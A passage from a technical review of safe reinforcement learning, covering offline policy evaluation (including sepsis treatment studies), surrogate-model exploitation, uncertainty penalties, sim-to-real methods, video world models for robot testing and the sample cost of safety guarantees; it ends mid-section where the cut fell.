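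On Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strict bound never led to a policy change with 50 episodes. It could certify an improvement with 900 episodes, or with 400 if the search kept the candidate closer to the old policy. A bootstrap bound, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the records, found improvements with as few as 50 episodes, but its guarantee is only approximate. All the bounds were conservative in practice, and fewer than 0.6% of the Mountain Car tests wrongly classified a policy as safe, although the setting allowed 5%. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses the bootstrap version to decide when a new driving policy may replace the current one.

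Thomas and colleagues also ran the test repeatedly, using each accepted policy to collect the next records. These records are closer to what the next candidate would do, so the bounds get tighter. With the two less strict bounds and 200 episodes, repeated testing reached a return of 0.7 to 0.86, compared with about 0.6 from a single round. But every round is another chance to accept a bad policy. Thomas and colleagues originally put the total risk at no more than 2δ, which Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*, corrected to kδ for k rounds. At δ = 5%, ten rounds may carry a risk of up to 50%.

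The test covers only return, but a designer could also apply it to costs by using the highest possible cost minus the actual cost. The subtraction is needed because the test cuts off large values. This is cautious for returns, since it makes them look worse, but it would make costs look smaller.

### Keeping the old behaviour where data are thin

Importance sampling multiplies a weight for each step, so the data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid the weights by restricting which policies the search may consider. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in each state in the records. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. It may shift the remaining probability to whichever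 well-recorded action looks best.

The table shows one state with a threshold of 10.

| Action | Times recorded | Estimated value | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 41 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Right | 28 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Up | 8 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Down | 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An ordinary learner would always choose "up", based on eight records. A looser version of SPIBB is allowed to lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it, so it would never choose "down" and would choose "right" 90% of the time.

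Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a small grid where moves sometimes go astray, generating records and training a policy 100,000 times. Ordinary learning from the records beat the old policy on average but fairly often produced a disastrous one. Even large sets of records contained some actions only once or twice, and ordinary learning treated a lucky result from so few tries as typical. The looser version of SPIBB beat the old policy even in the worst 1% of runs, and the strict version did slightly worse than the looser one. In a simulated helicopter task, DQN trained on records did worse than the old policy, while a neural version of SPIBB with a threshold of at least 8 beat it even in the worst tenth of runs. On other test problems where the old policy was poor, SPIBB was too cautious with small sets of records, and ordinary learning did better.

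Only the strict version has a proof. With probability 1 − δ, its policy is worse than the old one by at most

(4V<sub>max</sub> / (1 − γ)) √( (2/N) ln( 2|X||A|2<sup>|X|</sup> / δ ) )

minus the predicted improvement. N is the threshold, |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible return. For the grid, with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and N = 20, the first term is 128, although no return can exceed 1. The case for SPIBB at practical thresholds therefore rests on the experiments. A policy trained this way could also serve as the fallback policy for an agent that goes on learning.

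### Treating sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors must repeatedly decide how much fluid and how much blood pressure-raising medication to give. Researchers usually divide each treatment into five dose levels, which gives 25 possible actions every four hours, and reward a policy at the end if the patient survives.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tested how far estimates from past medical records can be trusted. Of 3,855 test patients, only about 25 had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended. Their stays averaged 3.7 time intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. Under one weighted estimator, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy.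 The only patients who matched that policy were those doctors had left untreated, mostly because they were less ill.

Policies that stay closer to normal practice are easier to evaluate. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* makes recommendations only where doctors already treat similar patients differently. Its effective sample sizes were between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, November 2026) used a language model trained to imitate doctors to propose treatments, and a second model to choose among them. A doubly robust estimate put the resulting policy's value 0.214 above the doctors' on the study's reward scale (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Fitted Q evaluation agreed, but both estimates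 come from the same kind of hospital records, so anything missing from those records would affect both.

A prominent example is OVISS, a study published in *JAMA* in 2025 on when to start the drug vasopressin. It used records of more than 14,000 patients and projected that its policy would lower the odds of death by 19%. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that the records lacked important influences such as the choice of antibiotics. The study's sensitivity analysis suggests that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole benefit if its associations with vasopressin use and mortality were each at least 46%. Randomised trials of such drugs have found only weak evidence of lower mortality.

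In *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the policy started vasopressin when patients were on about 0.20 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice. A randomised trial can test such a difference directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes one that randomly assigns hospitals to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of either 0.1 or 0.4, so sicker patients do not systematically end up in one group.

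### Do the estimates pick the better policy?

An engineer choosing among candidate policies needs only to rank them correctly, even if every estimate of their value is somewhat wrong. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, cites work by Tang and Wiens in which the ranking from fitted Q evaluation had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking. The correlation was below 0.3 when policies were ranked by the values that the learning algorithms had assigned to their own policies. In Rhee's study of Korean stroke patients, values that the algorithms assigned in this way were 5 to 131 times as high as those from fitted Q evaluation.

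But fitted Q evaluation can also find an improvement that isn't there. With disability after one year as the outcome, it estimated that Rhee's learned policy was 0.0133 better than the doctors' on a scale from 0 to 1. Rhee then subtracted from each outcome the value a model had predicted from the patient's condition on admission, and the estimated advantage became −0.0004. This subtraction lowers the true value of both policies equally, so the true difference stays the same and at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Rhee argues that the advantage in the first estimate came from the severity of the stroke rather than from treatment. Analyses of three-month outcomes with other methods also found little or no benefit.

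Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, trained policies on records of a simulated clinician treating 30 simulated diabetes patients, then estimated the policies' returns. Because the patients were simulated, they could check these estimates by running the policies. Fitted Q evaluation was fairly accurate on the original records. When they first averaged the records over intervals of two or four hours, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. All the policies trained on four-hour averages did worse than the clinician.

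Averaging records over time intervals can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. If a nurse measures high blood sugar and raises the insulin dose within the same interval, the processed record may show the dose first and the high reading as its result. Sepsis studies commonly use four-hour intervals. Of 50 clinical studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 resampled their data in a similar way, and 45 evaluated their policies only on past records.

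Estimators can also differ on which policy is best. In *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026), which concerns insurers' approval of treatments, weighted importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation ranked different policies first but agreed on which two were worst. Such agreement may be enough to rule out bad policies before a trial. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) finds that the effective sample size gives useful advance warning of unreliable estimates, at least for one-step decisions. It also finds that estimates are too high when the same data are used to train and evaluate a policy.

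### Actions nobody took

If the old policy never chose an action in some state, π<sub>b</sub> is zero, the ratio is undefined and the records don't show what the action does there. Plain importance sampling leaves out episodes with that action, so it underestimates non-negative returns and costs. Fitted Q evaluation still produces an estimate, but only by extrapolating from other actions or states. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals depend on modelling assumptions and do not reliably show when the data are insufficient.

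Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Doctors almost always treated these patients aggressively, and many died anyway. Because the algorithm had no data on similar patients left untreated, it rated that untried option above treatments with known poor results.

More records of the same kind would not have corrected the error, because they would not show what happens to such patients without treatment either. Finding that out would require a trial or an assumption that links the untried action to recorded ones, as with the cart's two unlabelled commands.

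## When does a surrogate approve a policy that fails in reality?

Unlike past records, a surrogate model can predict how well any policy will perform, including one that takes actions nobody has tried. Some predictions are too favourable, and a search for the policy with the best prediction tends to select one of those, so the policy that reaches a real trial usually performs worse than predicted. Researchers call this model exploitation.

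### Why the top-ranked policy disappoints

The highest of many noisy predictions tends to be too high, just like the highest of many noisy returns. If 100 policies are equally good and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top score is about 2.5 too high on average. In general, according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the winner's average overestimate is

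σ m<sub>N</sub>,

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m<sub>N</sub> is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Economists know this effect as the winner's curse or the optimiser's curse.

A safety check with a fixed threshold is affected even more. Suppose every candidate has a true expected cost of 30, the budget is 25, and the cost predictions have errors with a standard deviation of 3. A single candidate passes only if the surrogate underestimates its cost by at least 5, which is unlikely. The last column of the table shows how quickly the chance that at least one candidate passes grows as the search tries more of them.

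| Policies compared | Winner's overestimate (σ = 1) | Chance that at least one unsafe policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | almost 100% |

Real candidates differ in quality, so searching still helps. If true returns also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 policies has a predicted return about 3.5 above the average and a true return about 1.8 above it, or half the predicted gain. An engineer who knew both standard deviations could correct for this by halving every predicted advantage, but nobody knows in advance the standard deviation of a neural network's errors on new policies.

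*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the problem arises even when a model is highly accurate on its training data. Evaluating the chosen policy on separate data removes the selection effect, as it does with past records. A second surrogate trained on the same data is a weaker check, because it probably shares many of the first one's errors. An optimiser can also find larger errors than random sampling would, since it keeps moving towards higher predictions. The smoothness of ESP's surrogate may limit this, but does not rule it out.

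### How small errors grow

Errors also accumulate over long predictions, as they did in the chlorine surrogate. Suppose a model misplaces a robot by 1 millimetre and every step enlarges the existing error by 10%. After 50 steps the error is about 12 centimetres, even if the model adds no new errors. In practice it does add new errors, because the misplaced robot may be in a situation unlike any in the training data.

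*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calculates how far ahead a model can safely look. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. A reversal larger than ε means that the model prefers one policy by more than ε although the other is truly better by more than ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such reversal can occur as long as 1/(1 − γ), the effective number of steps that count, is at most

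H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

With a model error of δ = 1% and ε = 1, the horizon H is 11 steps, which allows a discount factor of about 0.91. A discount factor of 0.99 needs a horizon of 100 steps, which requires a model error of at most about 0.01%. A model 100 times more accurate therefore extends the safe horizon only about ninefold.

Smaller reversals can still happen. The paper proves that, with finite numbers of states and actions, a model must rank some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it orders all of them exactly by their real performance or gives them all the same value. This also holds among nearly optimal policies, so restricting the search to good candidates does not remove the problem.

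### Accurate near typical behaviour, weak elsewhere

A surrogate also fails when a new policy reaches states outside the surrogate's training data. In *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning*, Cestero, Quartulli and Restelli (2025) measured this on four simulated tasks, training each surrogate on 100,000 steps. Some data came from points spread over the whole state space, and the rest came from episodes run by a random agent, an expert agent and an agent trained to visit as many different states as possible. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

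On the two complex robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, a mixture of all three agents' data gave the best average scores, 0.57 and 0.55. Data spread over the whole space gave scores below −1, partly because real episodes never reach many of those states. But surrogates trained on agents' episodes predicted well mainly near the paths those agents took and badly elsewhere.

In cart-pole, the expert barely moves the cart, so its data contain little about a pole that is about to fall. A surrogate trained on these data had an average score of 0.40 across all the test sets. Adding the random agent's data did not help, but adding the exploring agent's data as well raised the score to 0.85. An exploring agent can visit unusual states at no risk in a simulator, but on a real machine those visits may be the accidents that screening is supposed to prevent.

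Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a surrogate predicts rare accidents. If an accident happens once in 10,000 steps, a surrogate that never predicts one is right 99.99% of the time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that error bars can likewise be right on average but wrong for rare hazards.

### Shorter predictions

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which limits compounding errors by keeping simulations short and starting each one from a real state. The agent acts on the real system and stores its experience. It then picks stored states at random, uses an ensemble of neural networks to simulate a few steps from each, and trains the policy on the simulated data.

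On Hopper, MBPO performed best when the simulation length increased gradually from 1 step to 15, though single-step simulations kept much of the benefit. Simulations of 200 steps worked less well, and at 500 steps the agent could not learn effectively. On Ant, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the return that the model-free method SAC reached with three million. Janner and colleagues also checked for model exploitation and found that the model tended to underestimate returns.

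Later tests of MBPO were less favourable. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) ran it with the same settings on another collection of simulated tasks, and on six of them it did no better than a random policy. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) found that such failures occur even with single-step simulations, so error accumulating over simulated steps can't be the whole explanation. Simple changes to MBPO fixed the failure in one representative task.

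Short simulations are poorly suited to screening because 15 steps cannot show whether a policy will stay within its cost budget for 1,000. MBPO avoids this problem by running its current policy on the real system throughout training, which corrects the model but exposes the system to unscreened policies.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, studied agents that learn only from past records and so cannot correct the model by acting. Their method replaces the reward in the model with

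r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u(s, a) estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the predicted return of any policy is at most its true return. A policy can then no longer look better than it is.

The λ in the theorem is 99 when rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.99, so an error estimate u of 0.01 cancels almost the whole reward of a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ and take u from the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in an ensemble. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee.

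The penalty usually helped. MOPO scored higher than MBPO, which has no penalty, on eleven of twelve sets of records from simulated robots. In another test, the records showed Ant running straight ahead, and the agent had to learn to run at an angle. MOPO reached an average return of 2,531, compared with 14 for MBPO. But the penalty seems to have done harm on one set of Hopper records. On a scale where an expert scores 100, MOPO scored 24, MBPO scored 56, and a policy that imitated the records scored 112.

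*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the same kind of penalty with PPO for use on real robots. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) instead ends a simulated episode once the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Both approaches depend on the uncertainty estimate rising where the model is wrong.

### When all the models agree and are wrong

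Disagreement within an ensemble, the usual estimate of this uncertainty, can be small even where all the networks are wrong.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested three networks that predict how an encoded camera image will change. They used Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Under familiar conditions, the networks' disagreement ranked single-step errors fairly well (its correlation with the physical error was 0.56), but over long simulated episodes the ranking was little better than chance.

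The researchers then made the floor slippery partway through an episode. The error in the predicted position of the block rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these episodes, less than its 5% false alarm rate under normal conditions. A change in lighting, which did not affect the motion, increased disagreement more than any change in friction did.

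Khan and Šiljak concluded that the failure occurs because the networks don't use the block's responses to earlier pushes, which would reveal a slippery floor. A larger ensemble of the same kind would therefore probably not help. Their result comes from one simulated task with three networks, but *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) also found that disagreement was informative only near familiar behaviour. The correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68 when the actions came from policies trained for the task and 0.03 when they were random.

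Measuring the difference between each prediction and what happened worked better. This difference roughly doubled on the slippery floor. A robot could use it to stop during a trial, but not to decide whether to start one, because it can only be measured once the trial is under way.

### Correcting the model with real data

Retraining on real-world data can remove a model's error once someone has found it. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a policy trained to make a robot pick up a box exploited errors in the learned model. In one simulated episode, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand pulled the box closer without touching it. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and added the resulting data to the training set. The retrained model no longer made these mistakes.

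Correcting the error this way carried little risk because a failed grasp harms nobody. As with DQN's overrated actions, correcting a more dangerous error may require an accident. Retraining also corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates, because a policy that the model overrates gets a trial that exposes the error, while one that it underrates may never run. The new model also has errors of its own, which the next search can exploit.

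### Randomised simulators

Engineers can also build a simulator from physical equations instead of learning one from data. The simulator will still differ from the real machine, for example in friction or motor strength. Roboticists call this difference the sim-to-real gap and commonly address it with domain randomisation, which trains one policy on many versions of the simulator with different physical settings.

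Averaging over the versions can hide a dangerous one, as it would have in the SBSRL example with five models. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, therefore penalise disagreement between the versions, as SOOPER does when it trains fallback policies in simulation. The cost of each step becomes

c(s, a) + λ v(s, a).

Here v(s, a) is the variance of the versions' predictions of the next state, summed over all state variables. If the variance is 0.04 and λ is 5, a harmless step has a cost of 0.2, and 100 such steps use 20 of the budget of 25. The policy learns to avoid situations where the outcome depends on settings nobody knows exactly.

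As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and then ran them on a remote-controlled race car (five trials per policy) and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot (ten trials). For the Go1, a step counted as unsafe if any joint entered the outer quarter of its range. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR's policies met it on both. SPiDR's policies also performed about as well as the others on the Go1 and better on the race car, because the others often overshot the target there.

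In a simulated version of the race car task, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy trained with domain randomisation still broke the limit. Eight simulators were enough for SPiDR to estimate the disagreement, with little extra computation.

The safety theorem holds if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the true sim-to-real gap. As and colleagues base the penalty on disagreement among the randomised simulators, which they justify by assuming that the real system is close to the simulators' average. If all the simulators leave out the same effect, they may all make the same wrong prediction, as the networks did on the slippery floor. SPiDR did tolerate one such omission. It was trained on a simple car model without tyre forces and was the only method tested that stayed within the budget on a more realistic model.

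Choosing the size of λ still takes judgment. For this, As and colleagues suggest starting with a large value on the real machine and lowering it until the measured cost approaches the budget. The first trial is safe only if the initial value is large enough, and each reduction is a new experiment on the machine.

### Testing robots in generated video

Physical simulators need a model of every object, and building these models is laborious for kitchens and offices. Video world models instead learn from recordings to generate the camera images a robot would see after each action. The policy responds to these images as if they were real.

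In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to simulate a robot with two arms and four cameras. The team tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. People judged whether each eight-second video showed a success. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

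The team then changed the background, added soft toys as distractions or replaced the object to be moved. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86. The simulator correctly predicted that new objects would be the hardest change to handle. All the policies did badly with them, which made it hard to tell which was better.

Several studies from 2026 report similar or higher correlations. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted success rates for six policies, each with 90 real sessions, correlated at 0.983 with the actual rates. The model received a fixed sequence of actions for each session, so the policies did not have to react to generated images. *ProWorld* (2026) tested three policies that had to react to generated images, and reported a correlation of 0.95 over four tasks. *PlayWorld* (2026) reported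 0.88 with 20 real runs per policy, and the kinds of failure it predicted broadly matched the real ones.

A model's predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with the real ones. If three policies succeed in 20%, 30% and 40% of real trials and the model predicts 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation is 1. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes such predictions as useful for ranking policies even when the rates do not match. As with ESP, a ranking alone is not enough to approve a policy for a trial.

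Unlike the Veo simulator, some video models are too optimistic. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two models on three policies and three tasks, with five real runs for each combination. Both models tended to make the tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models often showed a failed grasp as a success, which inflated the success rates of weak policies most. According to its fitted line, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed 18% of the time. Extra training reduced the apparent rate to about 9%, though the study used a conventional simulator instead of a real robot.

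These studies measure whether the robot completes its task, which it can do while injuring someone. Accident rates are also much harder to estimate. Even 90 real sessions without an accident are compatible with a rate of 3.3% per session.

The Gemini Robotics Team tested for unsafe behaviour separately. They used an image editor to add hazards to photographs of the robot's workspace, and a language model to select scenes where the danger depended on both the image and the instruction. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors inside when told to close the laptop. The team rebuilt these scenes with props and saw the same behaviour on the real robot.

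The results are examples and don't include an estimate of how many dangers the simulator misses. The team reports that the simulator models contact between objects poorly, especially small ones, and sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere. It can reveal a dangerous policy before a real trial, but finding no danger is only weak evidence that the policy will avoid accidents that depend on precise contact or take longer than eight seconds to develop.

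## What does safety cost in samples, and when does it save them?

Screening policies on a surrogate usually saves real trials, because most poor policies never run. In ESP's cart-pole experiment, only five of every 250 policies ran on the real system, which also avoided the falls the others would have caused. Guaranteeing that every trial is safe can increase the number of trials needed, because the agent has to skip informative trials until it can prove them safe, and proving this may take many cautious trials. SOOPER and SBSRL both screen policies and guarantee safety, so they may need more or less data than an unsafe learner, depending on which effect is larger.

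### The price of meeting a limit exactly

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculate how much data an algorithm needs to solve a CMDP with S states and A actions. The algorithm can ask a simulator for the result of any action in any state, so its experiments do no harm. It has to find a policy whose return is within ε of the best allowed policy's. If this policy may also exceed the safety budget by ε, the number of queries is roughly

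SA / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² ),

leaving out constants and logarithms. An unconstrained problem of the same size needs just as many. If the policy has to meet the budget exactly, the number rises to

SA / ( (1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ² ),

where ζ is the slack, the difference between the budget d and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so a cleverer algorithm cannot avoid this price in the worst case.

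The extra factor comes from the need for a safety margin. If the algorithm's cost estimates can be off by e, it has to aim for a cost of d − e. It can do this by running the safest policy with probability e/ζ and the best allowed policy otherwise. With rewards of at most 1 per step, running the safest policy can lower the return by up to 1/(1 − γ), so the mixture loses up to e / (ζ(1 − γ)) on average. To keep this loss below ε, the estimates have to be accurate to within εζ(1 − γ) instead of ε. Halving the error takes four times as much data, so the total grows by a factor of 1 / (ζ²(1 − γ)²).

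The table shows this factor for a budget of 25 and γ = 0.99.

| Cost of the safest policy | Slack | Data needed, relative to the approximate version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 16 times |
| 5 | 20 | 25 times |
| 20 | 5 | 400 times |
| 24 | 1 | 10,000 times |

When the budget is zero, there is no slack because costs cannot be negative, so the bound is infinite. An agent that must avoid every accident therefore needs some other kind of knowledge, such as a set of actions known to be harmless.

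A robot cannot jump to an arbitrary state to collect data there. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove similar results for an agent that learns from ordinary episodes of H steps. It needs about SAH³/ε² episodes if small violations are acceptable and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if they are not, so ruling out violations multiplies the number of episodes by about H²/ζ². But only the policy returned at the end has to meet the budget. During learning, the analysis limits the sum of J<sub>c</sub>(π<sub>n</sub>) − d over all episodes, so cautious episodes can cancel out dangerous ones.

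### The price of staying safe while learning

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, require the expected cost to stay within the budget in every learning episode. Their agent starts with a safe policy whose expected cost d<sub>0</sub> it knows. They prove that its regret over N episodes is at most about

( H³ / (d − d<sub>0</sub>) ) S √(AN),

while the corresponding bound for earlier methods that may break the limit during learning is H² S √(AN). The safe bound is therefore larger by a factor of H / (d − d<sub>0</sub>). With 100-step episodes, this factor is 5 if the starting policy leaves 20 units of the budget unused and 100 if it leaves only one. Average regret per episode falls with the square root of N, so reaching the same average takes 25 or 10,000 times as many episodes. These figures compare upper bounds, and the real difference may be smaller.

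Too much caution can stop learning almost completely. Bura and colleagues also tested OptPess-LP, an earlier safe method whose theoretical regret is only moderately worse than DOPE's. In practice, it added such a large safety penalty to rarely tried actions that it repeated its starting policy for long stretches, and its regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes. DOPE keeps a similar penalty but offsets it with a bonus for trying those actions, and it also plans with the most favourable model that fits the data. It clearly outperformed the earlier methods in simulations.

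Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, are more optimistic, finding that their safe agent needs no more episodes than the best unconstrained methods, up to constant factors. The agent first explores without any reward, and must later find a good policy for whatever reward and safety limit someone chooses. It starts with a known safe policy, adding only a little randomness, until its model predicts that policy's safety cost accurately. It then explores with the policy its model is most uncertain about, choosing only among those whose predicted safety cost, plus the model's possible error, stays within the limit set for exploration.

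A budget on average cost lets an agent study a dangerous policy by running it only some of the time. Suppose the known policy has a cost of 5 per episode, the dangerous one has a cost of 105, and the budget is 25. An agent that picks the dangerous policy at random in one episode out of five has an expected cost of exactly 25. It collects data on that policy at a fifth of the normal rate, a slowdown that does not affect a comparison that ignores constant factors. However, on average, one episode in five still has a cost of 105. If one such episode would destroy the robot, the agent cannot collect data this way and the optimistic conclusion does not apply.

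### Why the bounds for SOOPER and SBSRL need smooth dynamics

Bounds that grow with the number of states are useless for a robot whose position and speed can take infinitely many values. The theorems for SOOPER and SBSRL use the information gain Γ<sub>N</sub> instead, which measures how much N measurements could reveal about the system:

Γ<sub>N</sub> = max ½ log det( I + K/σ² ).

K is the matrix of kernel values for the N measured inputs, σ² is the noise variance, I is the identity matrix, and the maximum runs over all choices of inputs.

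Suppose the unknown function and the noise have the same variance. If the function's values at different inputs are independent, 1,000 measurements at different inputs have an information gain of 347. If the function is constant, the gain is only 3.5, because all 1,000 measurements are of the same number. Smooth functions lie in between, and for common kernels the gain grows like a power of log N.

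For SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues prove that the regret over N episodes is at most proportional to

Γ<sup>7/2</sup> √N,

where Γ is the gain from about N log N measurements. If Γ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would double the total regret and halve the average per episode. But if Γ grew as fast as N<sup>1/7</sup>, the whole expression would grow in proportion to N. The agent could then lose the same amount in every episode forever without contradicting the theorem.

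The constant in front can be very large. One factor is inversely proportional to the smallest budget that would be left if the fallback policy took over from the best policy, so here too, less slack means more data. Another factor is e<sup>D²/(2σ<sub>a</sub>²)</sup>, where D is the range of possible actions and σ<sub>a</sub> measures how randomly the fallback policy acts. For D = 2 and σ<sub>a</sub> = 0.5, this is almost 3,000. This factor arises because the agent has to learn about the best policy's actions partly from episodes where the fallback policy acted, and a fallback policy with little randomness rarely takes those actions.

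For SBSRL, Vignola and colleagues limit the number of episodes before learning stops. This happens once no safe policy would pass through uncertain enough states, and the information gain limits how much uncertainty there is to remove. With T steps per episode, learning ends at the latest when the number of episodes n satisfies

n ≥ C Γ<sub>nT</sub>³ / ε²,

where C depends on the problem. The final policy's return is then within ε of the best policy the agent can reach safely.

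Because Γ also grows with n, this condition may never hold. With C = 1, ε = 0.1 and T = 100, learning stops after at most about 570,000 episodes if Γ<sub>N</sub> equals the natural logarithm of N. If Γ<sub>N</sub> equals the cube root of N, the right-hand side is 10,000n, which n can never reach. Vignola and colleagues therefore assume that Γ<sub>N</sub>³ grows more slowly than N. Many smooth kernels satisfy this, but a system with frequent collisions may not fit such a kernel.

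In practice, SBSRL needs far fewer episodes than such a calculation suggests. The race car improved within 75 episodes. On the pendulum task, SBSRL also learned faster than two versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes only exploring, because it could pursue reward from the start.

### Good policies the agent cannot reach

SBSRL's theorem covers a policy only if it can be changed gradually into a policy known to be safe at the start, with every policy along the way staying below the budget by a margin larger than ε + Δ. Here Δ is an allowance for the difference between the sampled models and the real system.

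SafeOpt could not cross a dip in the walking robot's stability score, and SBSRL can get stuck in the same way. Suppose a robot could avoid a long detour by jumping over a ditch at high speed, but would fall in at medium speed. More slow runs would help only if they showed how the robot moves at high speed. An engineer could provide this information with an accurate simulator or a recording of another robot's jump.

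Learning more precisely can extend the theorem to paths it would otherwise exclude. Suppose the policies on the way to a better one have a cost of 24, the budget is 25 and Δ is 0.3. With ε = 2, the theorem covers only paths with costs below 22.7. With ε = 0.5, the limit rises to 24.2, so the theorem covers this path, but the bound on the number of episodes is at least 16 times higher.

SOOPER explores only where its fallback policy could still finish the episode within the budget, so the fallback policy limits what the agent can learn. Suppose the best route crosses a narrow bridge, with a cost of 10 up to the middle and 5 after that. If the fallback policy took over in the middle, it would scrape the railing and add 20. The total of 30 exceeds the budget of 25, so the agent never learns to cross, even though the best policy would have a cost of only 15. Wendl and colleagues exclude such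 cases by assuming that the fallback policy's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's in any state. Without this assumption, the agent finds only the best policy it can safely reach from the fallback policy. An engineer may then gain more by improving the fallback policy than by running more trials.

### Traps and asking for help

An agent that must approach optimal performance in every environment it might face may eventually destroy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an agent has to try everything infinitely often. If it stopped trying some sequence of actions, it would fall short in an environment where that sequence had become the best choice.

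Every conceivable event therefore eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to cause. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. The theorem excludes environments that offer nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that recognised this could safely stop exploring. For all existing agents of this type, however, the conclusion holds even in those environments. The result concerns unlimited time, so it does not show how soon an accident would happen. But it shows that the limited reach of SOOPER and SBSRL has an advantage, because an agent that need not match unreachable policies can leave some things untried.

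An agent can also avoid dangerous trials by asking a human mentor for help. The agent of Plaut and colleagues asks less and less often, but the total number of questions can still be large. Suppose a robot on a 10-metre track asks whenever it is more than half a metre from every place where it has asked before. It will ask at most 20 times, however long it runs. But if the state consists of six variables, each with a range of 10 units, and a difference of more than half a unit in any of them counts as unfamiliar, the limit is 20<sup>6</sup>, or 64 million questions. This much human labour may be practical only if the agent meets a small part of all possible situations. The mentor also may not know the best policy.

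### How many clean trials show that a policy is safe?

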